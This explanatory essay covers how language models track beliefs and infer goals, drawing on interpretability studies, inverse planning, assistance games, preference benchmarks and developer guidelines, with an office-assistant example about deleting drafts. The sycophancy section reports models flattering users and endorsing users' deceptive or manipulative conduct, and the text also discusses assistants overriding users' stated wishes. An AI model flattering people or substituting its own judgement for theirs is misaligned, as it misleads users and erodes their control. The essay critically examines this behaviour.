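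### What a right answer can show

A model can give the right answer because the question was in its training data. This problem, called contamination, is a particular risk with the false-belief task, which psychologists and AI researchers have described many times. New stories prevent a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it may still recognise the pattern, as Claude did with the flower on the suitcase.

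Researchers have also asked whether simple patterns in text could be enough to pass these tests. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 models with publicly available weights. Larger models were more sensitive to what a character could have known, according to a summary in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026). But the statistics of language didn't fully explain how people answered, so people seem to rely on something else as well.

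*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that shows how much a model can do by recalling a rule. The experiment tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on Moore's paradox. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true but is absurd to assert. By asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents themselves as believing it, but then denies believing it.

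The models mostly recognised that sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" were odd, and rewording them made no difference. The researchers then described a situation in which the sentence makes sense. A teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads, "The side gate is closed," and adds, "but I don't believe that." Reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit Robin to believing it. With reasoning switched on, the models accepted the odd sentence 53 percentage points more often in this situation, and an ordinary sentence 6 points more often.

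The models therefore handled new wording and responded correctly to changed facts, but Zheng and colleagues still found signs that they weren't reasoning about Robin. The researchers asked each model what it would say in various states of belief and, separately, what state a speaker was probably in after saying a sentence. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a listener infers a speaker's state by considering what the speaker would say in each one, so the two sets of answers should be consistent. They weren't, and reasoning made the mismatches more frequent. Haiku and the Qwen models also mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were applying a rule.

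Success on Moore's sentences is weak evidence of how the assistant would handle a user who is wrong about a folder, because no famous paradox covers that case. The assistant might handle Moore's sentences by recalling the paradox, as a philosophy student might, and a recalled rule can work well where it applies.

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that theory of mind requires a causal model of how mental states lead to behaviour, and that the usual benchmarks, which only count right answers, don't test for one. Asking several connected questions is one way to look for such a model. If a system answers that the user believes the document is in the other folder, it should also predict that the user will look there and be surprised to find it missing. FANToM's strict score works on a similar principle, so it may be more informative than an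 average over separate questions.

Even consistent answers don't show how a model arrives at them, though researchers can investigate this by looking inside the model. They also don't show that the model will use what it knows when it acts. A question such as "Where does the user think the final version is?" indicates that the user's belief matters, while the request to clear out the old drafts doesn't.

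## How models represent beliefs internally

Two models could both answer that the user will look in the other folder, one by tracking what the user has seen and the other by following a pattern in the wording. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine what happens inside each model before it answers.

A language model represents each token as a vector, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a logit, a raw score that it then converts into a probability. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

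### Reading activity and changing it

A probe tests whether someone can read a property from a model's activity. Researchers run many stories through the model, record the vectors at some layer, and train a simple classifier to predict the property from them. If the classifier does well on new stories, the vectors contain information about the property.

In an intervention, researchers change the model's internal activity and observe the effect on its answer. They may copy part of the activity from the model's run on one story into its run on another, or steer the model by adding a fixed vector to the activity.

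A probe can detect information in a model that plays no part in the model's answer. Similarly, an auditor could work out from an office's electricity bills which evenings people stayed late, even though nobody there reads the bills to decide when to go home. Only an intervention can show that the model uses the information.

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, researchers gave several small models the text "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," and had them complete a sentence about either Anna's belief or reality. In one model, a probe on the vectors for the colour words perfectly distinguished the believed colour from the real one. The researchers then looked for the part of the activity that controlled the colour in answers about Anna's belief, and replaced it with the same part from a story with another colour. This affected answers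 about reality about nine-tenths as strongly as answers about her belief, so the part they replaced encoded a colour but not whether it was the believed or the real one.

The model selected between the facts and Anna's belief at the end of the question. Copying a small part of the activity at that point from another context switched the answer from one to the other, in either direction, in every case, but never transferred the other context's colour.

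Interventions can mislead too, because an edit may force a model into a state it never reaches on its own. So the researchers also removed the switching part during otherwise normal runs. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about the belief fell from 96% to 0%, while removing a random part of the same size changed almost nothing.

### The character's view and the full story

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used both methods on short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" follows the story. One probe predicted whether Noor would believe the statement, and another predicted whether someone who knew the whole story would believe it. Zhu and colleagues treat this all-knowing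 view as the model's own belief.

In Mistral-7B, many attention heads could be used to predict whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance for predicting whether Noor believed it, but a group in the middle layers gave over 80% accuracy.

Steering along a direction for "true according to Noor but false in fact" worked, while steering towards "Noor thinks this is true" made no difference. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about characters' beliefs. The last column counts a story as correct only if the model answered both versions correctly.

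| | Character misses the change | Character sees the change | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unedited | 33 | 95 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 33 | 97 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66 | 85 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, unedited | 47 | 73 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 49 | 72 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74 | 63 | 38 |

Mistral improved overall, getting both versions right for nearly twice as many stories. DeepSeek did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and it got both versions right slightly less often than when it was steered in a random direction. Steering seems mostly to have pushed DeepSeek towards the outdated answer, whether or not the character had seen the change.

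Later work found that a character's belief is also harder to read reliably than the facts. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) probed 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families using the same kind of story. The probes read the all-knowing view with 95% accuracy even in a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. For the character's belief, accuracy was about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. In the Llama models, probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, so the original probes had probably found real structure.

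That structure was sensitive to wording that should have made no difference. Accuracy on the character's belief fell when the researchers put ten random tokens before the statement or added an irrelevant statement from another story, while accuracy on the all-knowing view stayed at around 95% or higher. An office assistant with this weakness would track what the folders contain more reliably than what the user thinks they contain.

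Bortoletto and colleagues corrected many wrong answers by steering models with a vector. In the chat version of Llama-2-13B, steering raised the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly from 47% to 91% when the question was what a character believed. When the question was what the character would do next, the same vector raised the share only from 38% to 54%. A model can therefore improve more at stating a belief than at predicting what follows from it.

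### How a model looks up a belief

Steering can show that some activity affects a model's answer, but not how the model arrives at it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a story like those in the paper, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla then fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model is then asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

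1. The model tags each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container, and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the tags for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which also holds the tag "second drink".
3. At the end of the question, the model gathers the tags for Carla and the cup again. Attention matches them to the same pair at "coffee" and brings back the tag "second drink", but not yet the word itself.
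4. The model uses that tag to find the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 are both what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model keeps one copy of a tag next to some stored information and carries another copy to the place where it needs that information, and attention connects the two. This is a sensible method when the question comes after the story, because the model can label information before it has the question and look it up later.

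The best evidence comes from an experiment that used two stories. In the original story, the correct answer was "coffee". The second story had different drinks and introduced the characters and containers in the opposite order. Its correct answer was "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the vector at the final token from the second story into the original one.

When researchers copied the vector from a layer after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which was wrong in both stories. This makes sense if the vector in those layers represented "first drink", because beer was the first drink in the original story. It would be hard to explain if the model were just repeating a memorised answer.

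In some stories, a sentence says whether one character can observe the other. The model creates a tag for that sentence and uses it at later tokens to retrieve information about the observed character. Replacing the activity for "cannot observe" with the activity for "can observe" made the model answer with the drink the character would have seen instead of "unknown". Prakash and colleagues think the retrieved information is the observed character's tag, but they couldn't tell for certain from stories with only two characters.

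These experiments used only stories that the model got right, so the mechanism explains the model's successes better than its failures. Most of the steps also have little to do with minds. The same tags would help a model work out who filled the cup, so it is unclear whether anything in the process is specific to beliefs.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python

In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three tasks with the same structure.

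- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
- **Photograph:** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Python:** A program makes a list `a`, sets `b = a.copy()`, and then changes an item in `a`. What is that item in `b`?

In each case, something keeps an old value after the world or the original list has changed, which Sahin and colleagues call divergence. Each task also has a version without divergence, in which Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives after the change, or the program uses `b = a`, which makes `b` another name for the same list.

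The main experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads. The researchers copied one head's output at the last token from one prompt into another and calculated its effect:

effect = (L_predicted − L_correct) after copying − (L_predicted − L_correct) before copying

L_correct is the logit of the correct answer, and L_predicted is the logit of the answer the model should move towards if the head carries the property under study. Some prompt pairs differed only in divergence, some only in the correct answer, and some in both.

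The heads that mattered most for divergence were in layers 29 to 35, and those that mattered most for retrieving the answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both properties changed in the belief stories, the sum of the two separate patterns of effects predicted the combined pattern with a correlation of 0.98. This suggests that the model detects divergence and retrieves the answer in two largely separate stages.

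The heads involved in detecting divergence were much the same in all three tasks. Across all 1,920 heads, the pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for Python code and at 0.76 with that for photographs. These figures count negative effects as zero, and including them lowers the correlation between beliefs and code to 0.87.

The same heads could still do different things in different tasks, so Sahin and colleagues also steered them. For each task, they calculated the average difference in the activity of 22 divergence heads between prompts with and without divergence. They then added the resulting directions to those heads while the model processed belief stories.

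| Where the direction came from | Shift towards the other answer in belief stories, in logits |
|---|---|
| Photograph stories | 23.2 |
| Belief stories | 20.9 |
| Python code | 15.6 |

These shifts are beyond what a random direction of the same length produced. Even a shift of 15.6 logits multiplies the odds of the other answer by about six million, so it matters more that all three directions worked than that photographs produced a larger shift than beliefs. The researchers rescaled each direction to the size of the normal difference in belief stories, so the table compares only where the directions point.

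Transfer was weaker in the other tasks. In the photograph stories, the direction from the Python task had 23% of the effect of the photograph task's own direction. In the Python task, the direction from the belief task had 36% of the effect of the Python task's own direction. The three tasks therefore share a signal, but each probably adds something to it.

How the signal leads to the answer is less clear. In false-belief stories, the retrieval heads normally attend more to the old location. When the researchers subtracted four times the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories, these heads attended more to the current location. Yet the model still gave the correct, old location 94% of the time, down from 97%. In true-belief stories, adding the difference had more effect, cutting accuracy from 93% to 64%, although a control direction based on shuffled labels also cut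 it to 78%. Sahin and colleagues call this part of their evidence suggestive. The retrieval heads' attention seems to only partly determine the answer.

Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same division between earlier divergence heads and later retrieval heads, and its divergence heads for beliefs also overlapped with those for photographs. The researchers ran the steering experiments and the comparison with Python only on Qwen.

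### A missing faculty, or machinery that is good enough

These results may mean that the models have no dedicated mechanism for reasoning about other minds and treat Alice much as they would a photograph, as a record that may be out of date. But Alice can also guess, hear rumours, or suspect that Bob has moved the truck, and a model that only checks for outdated records might handle those cases badly.

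On the other reading, general machinery applied to beliefs is enough, just as ordinary arithmetic is enough to split a restaurant bill. If the task is to notice that Alice's information is out of date and report the old location, a system that does this reliably has done what the task requires.

Other work supports the idea that models represent beliefs with a general mechanism. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied how models distinguish the facts from what is true in a belief, a work of fiction, the past or a hypothetical situation. In three model families, a part of the model's internal activity chosen because it controlled one of these contexts also controlled the others, far more than a random part did.

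None of this rules out belief-specific computation. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that finding shared heads doesn't show that there are no specialised ones. Their method may also favour shared machinery, because they intervened only at the last token. By then, the model may already have worked out that Alice missed the move. The photograph story states when the photographer took the picture, but in the belief story the model must infer what Alice doesn't know from the fact that she drove away. If the models have any computation specific to minds, this inference is a likely place for it.

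A model is likely to make mistakes in working out what another party believes, even if its general machinery is good enough to store and retrieve those beliefs. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Qwen models were much better at tracking where things were than at tracking who had access to that information.

Human brains seem to respond differently to stories about beliefs and stories about photographs. In *Taking common ground into account*, false-belief stories produced more activity than false-photograph stories in several regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) on both sides. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking*, which pooled many imaging studies, supports the view that the right TPJ mainly handles reasoning about beliefs and desires. Parts of the left TPJ were also active when people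 took another person's visual perspective.

It also isn't settled whether people have the specialised machinery that Sahin and colleagues didn't find in the models, although the usual interpretation is that they do. *Systematic Comparison of Brain Imaging Meta-Analyses of ToM with vPT* notes that memory, attention and language tasks also activate the TPJ. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* describes a debate over whether children understand false beliefs through a dedicated innate system or through general abilities such as working memory. Brain scans also share the weakness of probes, because they record activity without changing it, so the comparison is between interventions in models and correlations in people.

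The choice of models also limits the findings. Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma 2 date from 2024 and were small and old by the time Sahin and colleagues published their results in 2026. Researchers can intervene in them because their weights are public, unlike those of the strongest models. The strongest models also often reason in writing before they answer, so they could work out a belief over hundreds of tokens instead of in one pass through the layers.

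The stories were simple too. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates and one Python template, with a single change in each. They didn't test beliefs about beliefs, or a character who learns something new and then hears a false report. They also leave open whether the same heads help a model infer what someone wants. There is less reason to expect that, because an outdated photograph resembles a false belief, but photographs have nothing like desires.

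## Inferring what a person wants

Anyone who knows that Alice wants to find the food truck, and where she thinks it is, can predict where she will drive. An office assistant often has to infer the user's goal as well, from what the user says and does.

### Reasoning backwards from actions and words

Planning starts with a goal and looks for actions that lead to it. Inverse planning starts with the actions. The observer assumes that a person acts and speaks roughly sensibly given their goal, estimates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each possible goal, and applies Bayes' rule:

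P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal)

The pragmatic listener in the Rational Speech Acts model reasons backwards from words in the same way. Here, actions count as evidence too.

Suppose the user opens the invitation to Priya's meeting, skims the latest draft, and then asks the assistant to clear out the old drafts before the meeting. The user may want to prepare for the meeting by keeping only the relevant files in view, or may want to free up storage space. The table uses invented likelihoods to show the calculation.

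| | Be ready for the meeting | Free up storage |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood of the actions | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Likelihood of the words | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.075 |
| Probability after scaling | 0.76 | 0.24 |

Most of the evidence for the first goal comes from the actions, which are 2.7 times as likely under the first goal as under the second. The words are only 1.2 times as likely, and on their own would give the first goal a probability of 0.55. The result also depends on the prior. If the user had complained all week about a full disk, the assistant might have started with a probability of 0.8 for storage, and the same evidence would leave the first goal at 0.44.

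Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that the words and actions are independent once the goal is fixed. If the user's message had only described what they had just done, the assistant would be counting the same evidence twice.

A common way to define "roughly sensibly" is to make the probability of an action proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost is how much time or effort the person would need to reach the goal after taking that action. When β is 1, an action that saves one unit of cost is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. When β is 0, as with α in the Rational Speech Acts model, the person's choices give no information about the goal. When β is very high, one careless click could lead the system to almost rule out the user's real goal.

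The best action depends on how harmful each mistake would be, as well as on how probable each goal is. Suppose archiving the drafts causes no loss if the user wants to be ready for the meeting and a loss of 5 units if they want storage space, while deleting them causes a loss of 20 units in the first case and none in the second. If the probabilities of these goals are 0.76 and 0.24, the expected loss is 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for archiving and 0.76 × 20 = 15.2 for deleting. Archiving remains the better choice until the probability that the user wants to be ready for the meeting drops below 0.2.

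### An assistant that infers joint plans

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes a working assistant built on this principle, called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search). CLIPS treats the speaker as someone who has a plan for both parties in mind and mentions only part of it.

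1. For each possible goal, CLIPS works out a joint plan, covering what the person and the assistant would each do to reach the goal cheaply.
2. It assumes that the person carries out their own part and sometimes gives an instruction that mentions a few important steps, such as fetching a key.
3. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express those steps in the words they actually used.
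4. CLIPS updates the probability of each goal, then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all of them.

CLIPS leaves its own actions out of the evidence. Otherwise, an assistant that had been standing still could conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a grid world called Doors, Keys & Gems. The person wants one of four coloured gems, which are often behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. In one problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS fetches both. In another, the person asks CLIPS to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS chooses the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem, so it can help without knowing which gem the person wants.

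One hundred people in the US each judged 15 of the problems. The table compares their answers with those of CLIPS and other methods. Precision is the share of a method's chosen actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that it chose.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
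| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Inverse planning from words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Inverse planning from actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal reading, carried out efficiently | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |

No method could reach a probability of 1 for the true goal, because in some problems more than one goal is possible. CLIPS's judgements were also close to people's. Its probabilities for the goals correlated with their average ratings at 0.93, and its choices of how to help correlated at 0.96.

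On 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63 using both words and actions, compared with 0.37 using words alone and 0.25 using actions alone. In a typical problem, the person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer from the plates that it should bring three of each.

In both settings, words revealed more than actions, and using both worked clearly best. This supports the modest version of the claim that language matters for cooperation. However, the researchers wrote the problems so that both words and actions contained useful clues, so we can infer little about everyday requests from the size of the difference.

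The comparison with GPT-4V, a 2023 model, is out of date. It was also slightly unfair, because the model received only the last frame of each scene, while people watched the whole animation. The plan lengths also favour CLIPS somewhat, because the simulated person followed a joint plan of the kind CLIPS assumes, at least until the assistant visibly failed to do its part.

CLIPS checks every possible goal, which works when the goals are four gems but wouldn't work for everything an office worker might want. It also can't ask questions and doesn't consider which actions would reveal more about the goal.

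### When the person is mistaken

When CLIPS infers a person's plan, it also assumes that the person knows the real state of the world, such as where everything is. In the office example, an assistant that made this assumption could reason that nobody who wanted the document would ask to delete its only copy, and conclude that the user no longer wants it, even if the user didn't know it was the only copy.

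For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant is at first 95% sure the user wants the document. A user who wanted it and knew about the only copy would have a 1% chance of making this request, while a user who didn't want it would have a 50% chance. After the request, the probability that the user wants the document falls to about 28%.

Suppose the assistant also considers that the user may be mistaken. It splits the 95% probability that the user wants the document into 85% that they know where it is and 10% that they mistakenly believe there is a copy elsewhere. The mistaken user would also make the request with probability 0.5. The probability that the user wants the document is now 0.70, and a mistake is the most likely explanation of the request.

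An assistant therefore has to infer a user's beliefs and goals together. If it gets the beliefs wrong, it can be confident and completely wrong about what the user wants.

### Assistance games

CLIPS observes a person doing a task. But a person who knows that the assistant is learning from them may act differently to teach it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell described this situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and researchers now call it an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is at the start. Rohin Shah describes assistance games as a central example of cooperation between AI and people.

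Russell gives a small example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Harriet wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to her and a staple 1 − θ dollars. Her robot, Robbie, knows only that θ is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Robbie sees her choice and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

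Suppose θ is 0.48, so Harriet slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.04, since one of each is worth only $1. But Robbie would take two staples as a sign that she strongly prefers them and make 90 more, worth $46.80. If she makes one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50. Harriet does better overall by giving up four cents to show Robbie that she cares about both.

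By the same reasoning, she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ) dollars, two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51, which is the largest total in that range.

Harriet's choice works as a message even though she says nothing. An office worker could do something similar by archiving one draft by hand and leaving the rest to the assistant. This works only if the worker knows that the assistant will learn from the example. Otherwise, the assistant may treat an arbitrary choice as a lesson.

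Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that perfect solutions to assistance games are usually too hard to compute and may rely on people reasoning more strategically than they do. CLIPS avoids both problems by assuming a fixed model of how the person plans and speaks, which leaves only the assistant's side to solve.

### When more data does not help

An observer can learn a person's goal from behaviour only if different goals lead to different behaviour. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) gives a numerical example based on the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. In the example, a player refuses low offers either to protect a reputation or to keep a commitment.

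Let the sum be 1 and call any offer below 0.4 unfair. F is how much the responder dislikes accepting an unfair offer, which could also reflect a commitment never to do so. I is how much the responder expects to gain in later games from having refused one. The responder accepts an unfair offer s only if

s − F > I, or equivalently s > F + I.

An observer can therefore infer the sum of F and I from past games, but not how much each contributes. Clifton compares two responders with the same sum.

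| | F | I | Accepts offers above, in repeated games | Accepts offers above, in a one-off game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly keeping a commitment | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Mostly protecting a reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The last column differs because a one-off game has no later rounds, so I no longer counts.

Suppose a proposer in a one-off game is 90% sure that the responder is protecting a reputation. An offer just above 0.05 would leave the proposer about 0.95 with a probability of 0.9, for an expected payoff of 0.855. Either kind of responder would accept an offer just above 0.15, but that would leave the proposer only about 0.85. The proposer therefore makes the lower offer, and if the responder is committed, both get nothing. Watching another 10,000 repeated games beforehand would not have changed the proposer's 90% estimate.

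A proposer who gave each explanation a probability of 0.5 would expect only 0.475 from the low offer and would choose the safe offer. When the data fit both explanations equally well, the outcome depends on what the observer assumed at the start.

Clifton notes that the same problem affects learning human values, since many combinations of preferences and ways of making decisions produce the same behaviour. For example, a user who always accepts the assistant's suggested file names may like them or may never read them. The difference would show only if the assistant suggested a bad name for an important file.

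Separating these explanations requires a different kind of evidence, such as a new situation in which they predict different behaviour, or an answer from the person. An answer is more useful to the office assistant than to the proposer, because the user has no reason to mislead the assistant about file names, while a responder who is only protecting a reputation has a reason to claim an unbreakable commitment.

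### How well language models use preferences

Current assistants don't usually carry out these calculations explicitly, so researchers test whether a model's response fits what the user has said or shown.

The simplest case is a preference that the user has stated. PrefEval, a test that Siyan Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has 3,000 pairs, each with a preference and a later request. A user might mention that they hate crowds, talk about other things for a while, and then ask what to do in Paris at the weekend. A good answer would avoid the most crowded sights without the user having to mention crowds again.

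The researchers tested ten models in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens. When nothing prompted the models to consider the preference, most followed it less than 10% of the time after ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens. The conversation was still well within the length the models could process, so they had the information but failed to connect it with a request that didn't mention it. Better prompts helped, as did tools that searched the earlier conversation, but performance still declined as conversations grew longer.

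Training on examples from PrefEval improved the results considerably, which suggests the weakness came from the models' earlier training and wasn't a fixed limit. The models were all released before 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to the strongest models of December 2026.

Inferring a preference the user has never stated is harder. PersonaMem-v2, which Bowen Jiang and colleagues released in December 2025, tests this with long records of simulated users who mostly reveal their preferences only indirectly, through what they ask for. Leading models at the time answered 37% to 48% of the questions correctly. After training for this skill, a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters reached 53%, ahead of GPT-5. Here too, suitable training seems to have mattered more than general ability.

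High scores on such tests wouldn't guarantee good judgement, since an assistant can also apply a preference too widely. Someone who asks for vegetarian recipes may be vegetarian, or may only be cooking for a vegetarian guest.

### What pleases users and what serves them

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or good for them. It can result from the kind of ambiguity in Clifton's example. A user may rate a response highly because it was useful or merely because it was pleasant. The two explanations often predict the same rating, because people usually like useful answers. They predict different ratings when the user has a bad plan or is wrong about something, which is when an honest answer matters most.

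OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives. Talking to a sycophantic model left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

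The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic responses as better and trusted the model more. A developer who relied on those ratings would therefore have been encouraged to make the model more sycophantic. Longer-term evidence, such as whether users later regret following the advice, would more reliably distinguish pleasing users from helping them, but it is slower and harder to collect.

The user with the drafts would probably be happiest, for the moment, to hear "Done!", but a warning that the final version is missing would be far more useful.

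### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish documents that describe how their models should handle this tension. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI explains this value as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them", as quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

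*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes. One is to follow instructions only literally or try to win immediate approval, which makes a model least useful in cases that people didn't anticipate. The other is to decide privately what someone "really" wants, which replaces their judgement with the model's. OpenAI therefore asks the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat the decision it predicts as one they have already made.

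This advice fits the drafts well. The assistant can predict that the user would want to keep the document if they knew it was the only copy. That is a good reason to tell the user, but it doesn't authorise the assistant to reorganise the folder as it sees fit.

OpenAI also limits what the model should infer from a user's past behaviour. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority. Newsroom America reports that the model also shouldn't take a side merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

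Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) divides what a person wants into several parts. The table lists three of them with Anthropic's examples and shows how each part would apply to the drafts.

| | Anthropic's example | The drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options | The user wants the old drafts out of the folder |
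| Final goals | Someone who asks for one bug to be fixed wants the whole program to work | The user wants the meeting to go well |
| Background desiderata (unstated standards) | A programmer doesn't want a switch to another programming language | The user wants to keep the signed comments |

The third category covers things users might not mention even if asked about their goals, so an assistant can't rely on users to list them. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to make their own decisions and to consider their long-term wellbeing. It asks Claude to avoid being sycophantic or assuming too much about what someone "really" wants.

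Noticing a user's final goal doesn't give Claude permission to do everything that would serve it. If Claude finds other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, Anthropic wants it to point them out but not necessarily fix them. If the user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can object but should still try to do it the user's way.

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar advice about ordinary requests but explain it differently. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules for action, and contrasts it with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Anthropic gives more detail about what to look for in a request, while OpenAI is more explicit about how the user might react to learning something they don't yet know, which is crucial when the user is mistaken.

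Both documents describe what the developers are aiming for. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Mowshowitz also objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. For example, the assistant might warn the user about the missing document, and the user might immediately reply, "Just delete them." The user may have decided that the document doesn't matter, or may not have read the warning.

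## Asking, checking and repairing misunderstandings

If the user answers a warning with "Just delete them", the assistant could ask again to make sure they had read the warning, but the user would then have to stop and answer. People face the same trade-off whenever they talk, and psychologists had a good account of how they handle it long before AI assistants existed.

### How people check that they have understood each other

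Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" to mean the process by which people make what someone says part of their common ground. A speaker first offers an utterance for the partner to consider (the presentation phase), and the partner then gives evidence of having understood it (the acceptance phase). In one of their recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and only then does she answer "no". On this account, Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she understood it.

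A listener can fail to notice that someone spoke, notice but not catch the words, or catch the words but not the meaning. The user with the drafts could have missed the warning in any of these ways.

Understanding is never perfect, so people settle for what Clark and Brennan call "a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How strict that criterion is depends on what is at stake. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the phone number back more than 70% of the time, which would be out of place in casual gossip. A request to delete the only copy of a document calls for similarly careful checking.

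People also want positive evidence that they have been understood, and don't assume that silence means understanding. This evidence may be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", the partner's continued attention, or a reply that makes sense as the next turn. Such a reply is especially useful because it shows understanding while moving the conversation on. Without such replies, every acknowledgement would need its own acknowledgement.

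Some replies are better evidence than others that the user has read the warning. Someone who had only skimmed it could easily reply "Just delete them", but is unlikely to reply "Keep number 7 and delete the rest". The assistant would therefore learn more by asking which files to keep than by asking "Are you sure?"

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue in *Referring as a collaborative process* that people try to minimise the effort both parties spend, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Speakers often begin with a rough description because fixing it with the partner's help may take less time than composing a perfect one. Seen this way, "Clear out the old drafts" is a normal first attempt rather than a careless request, and it relies on the listener to speak up if something is unclear.

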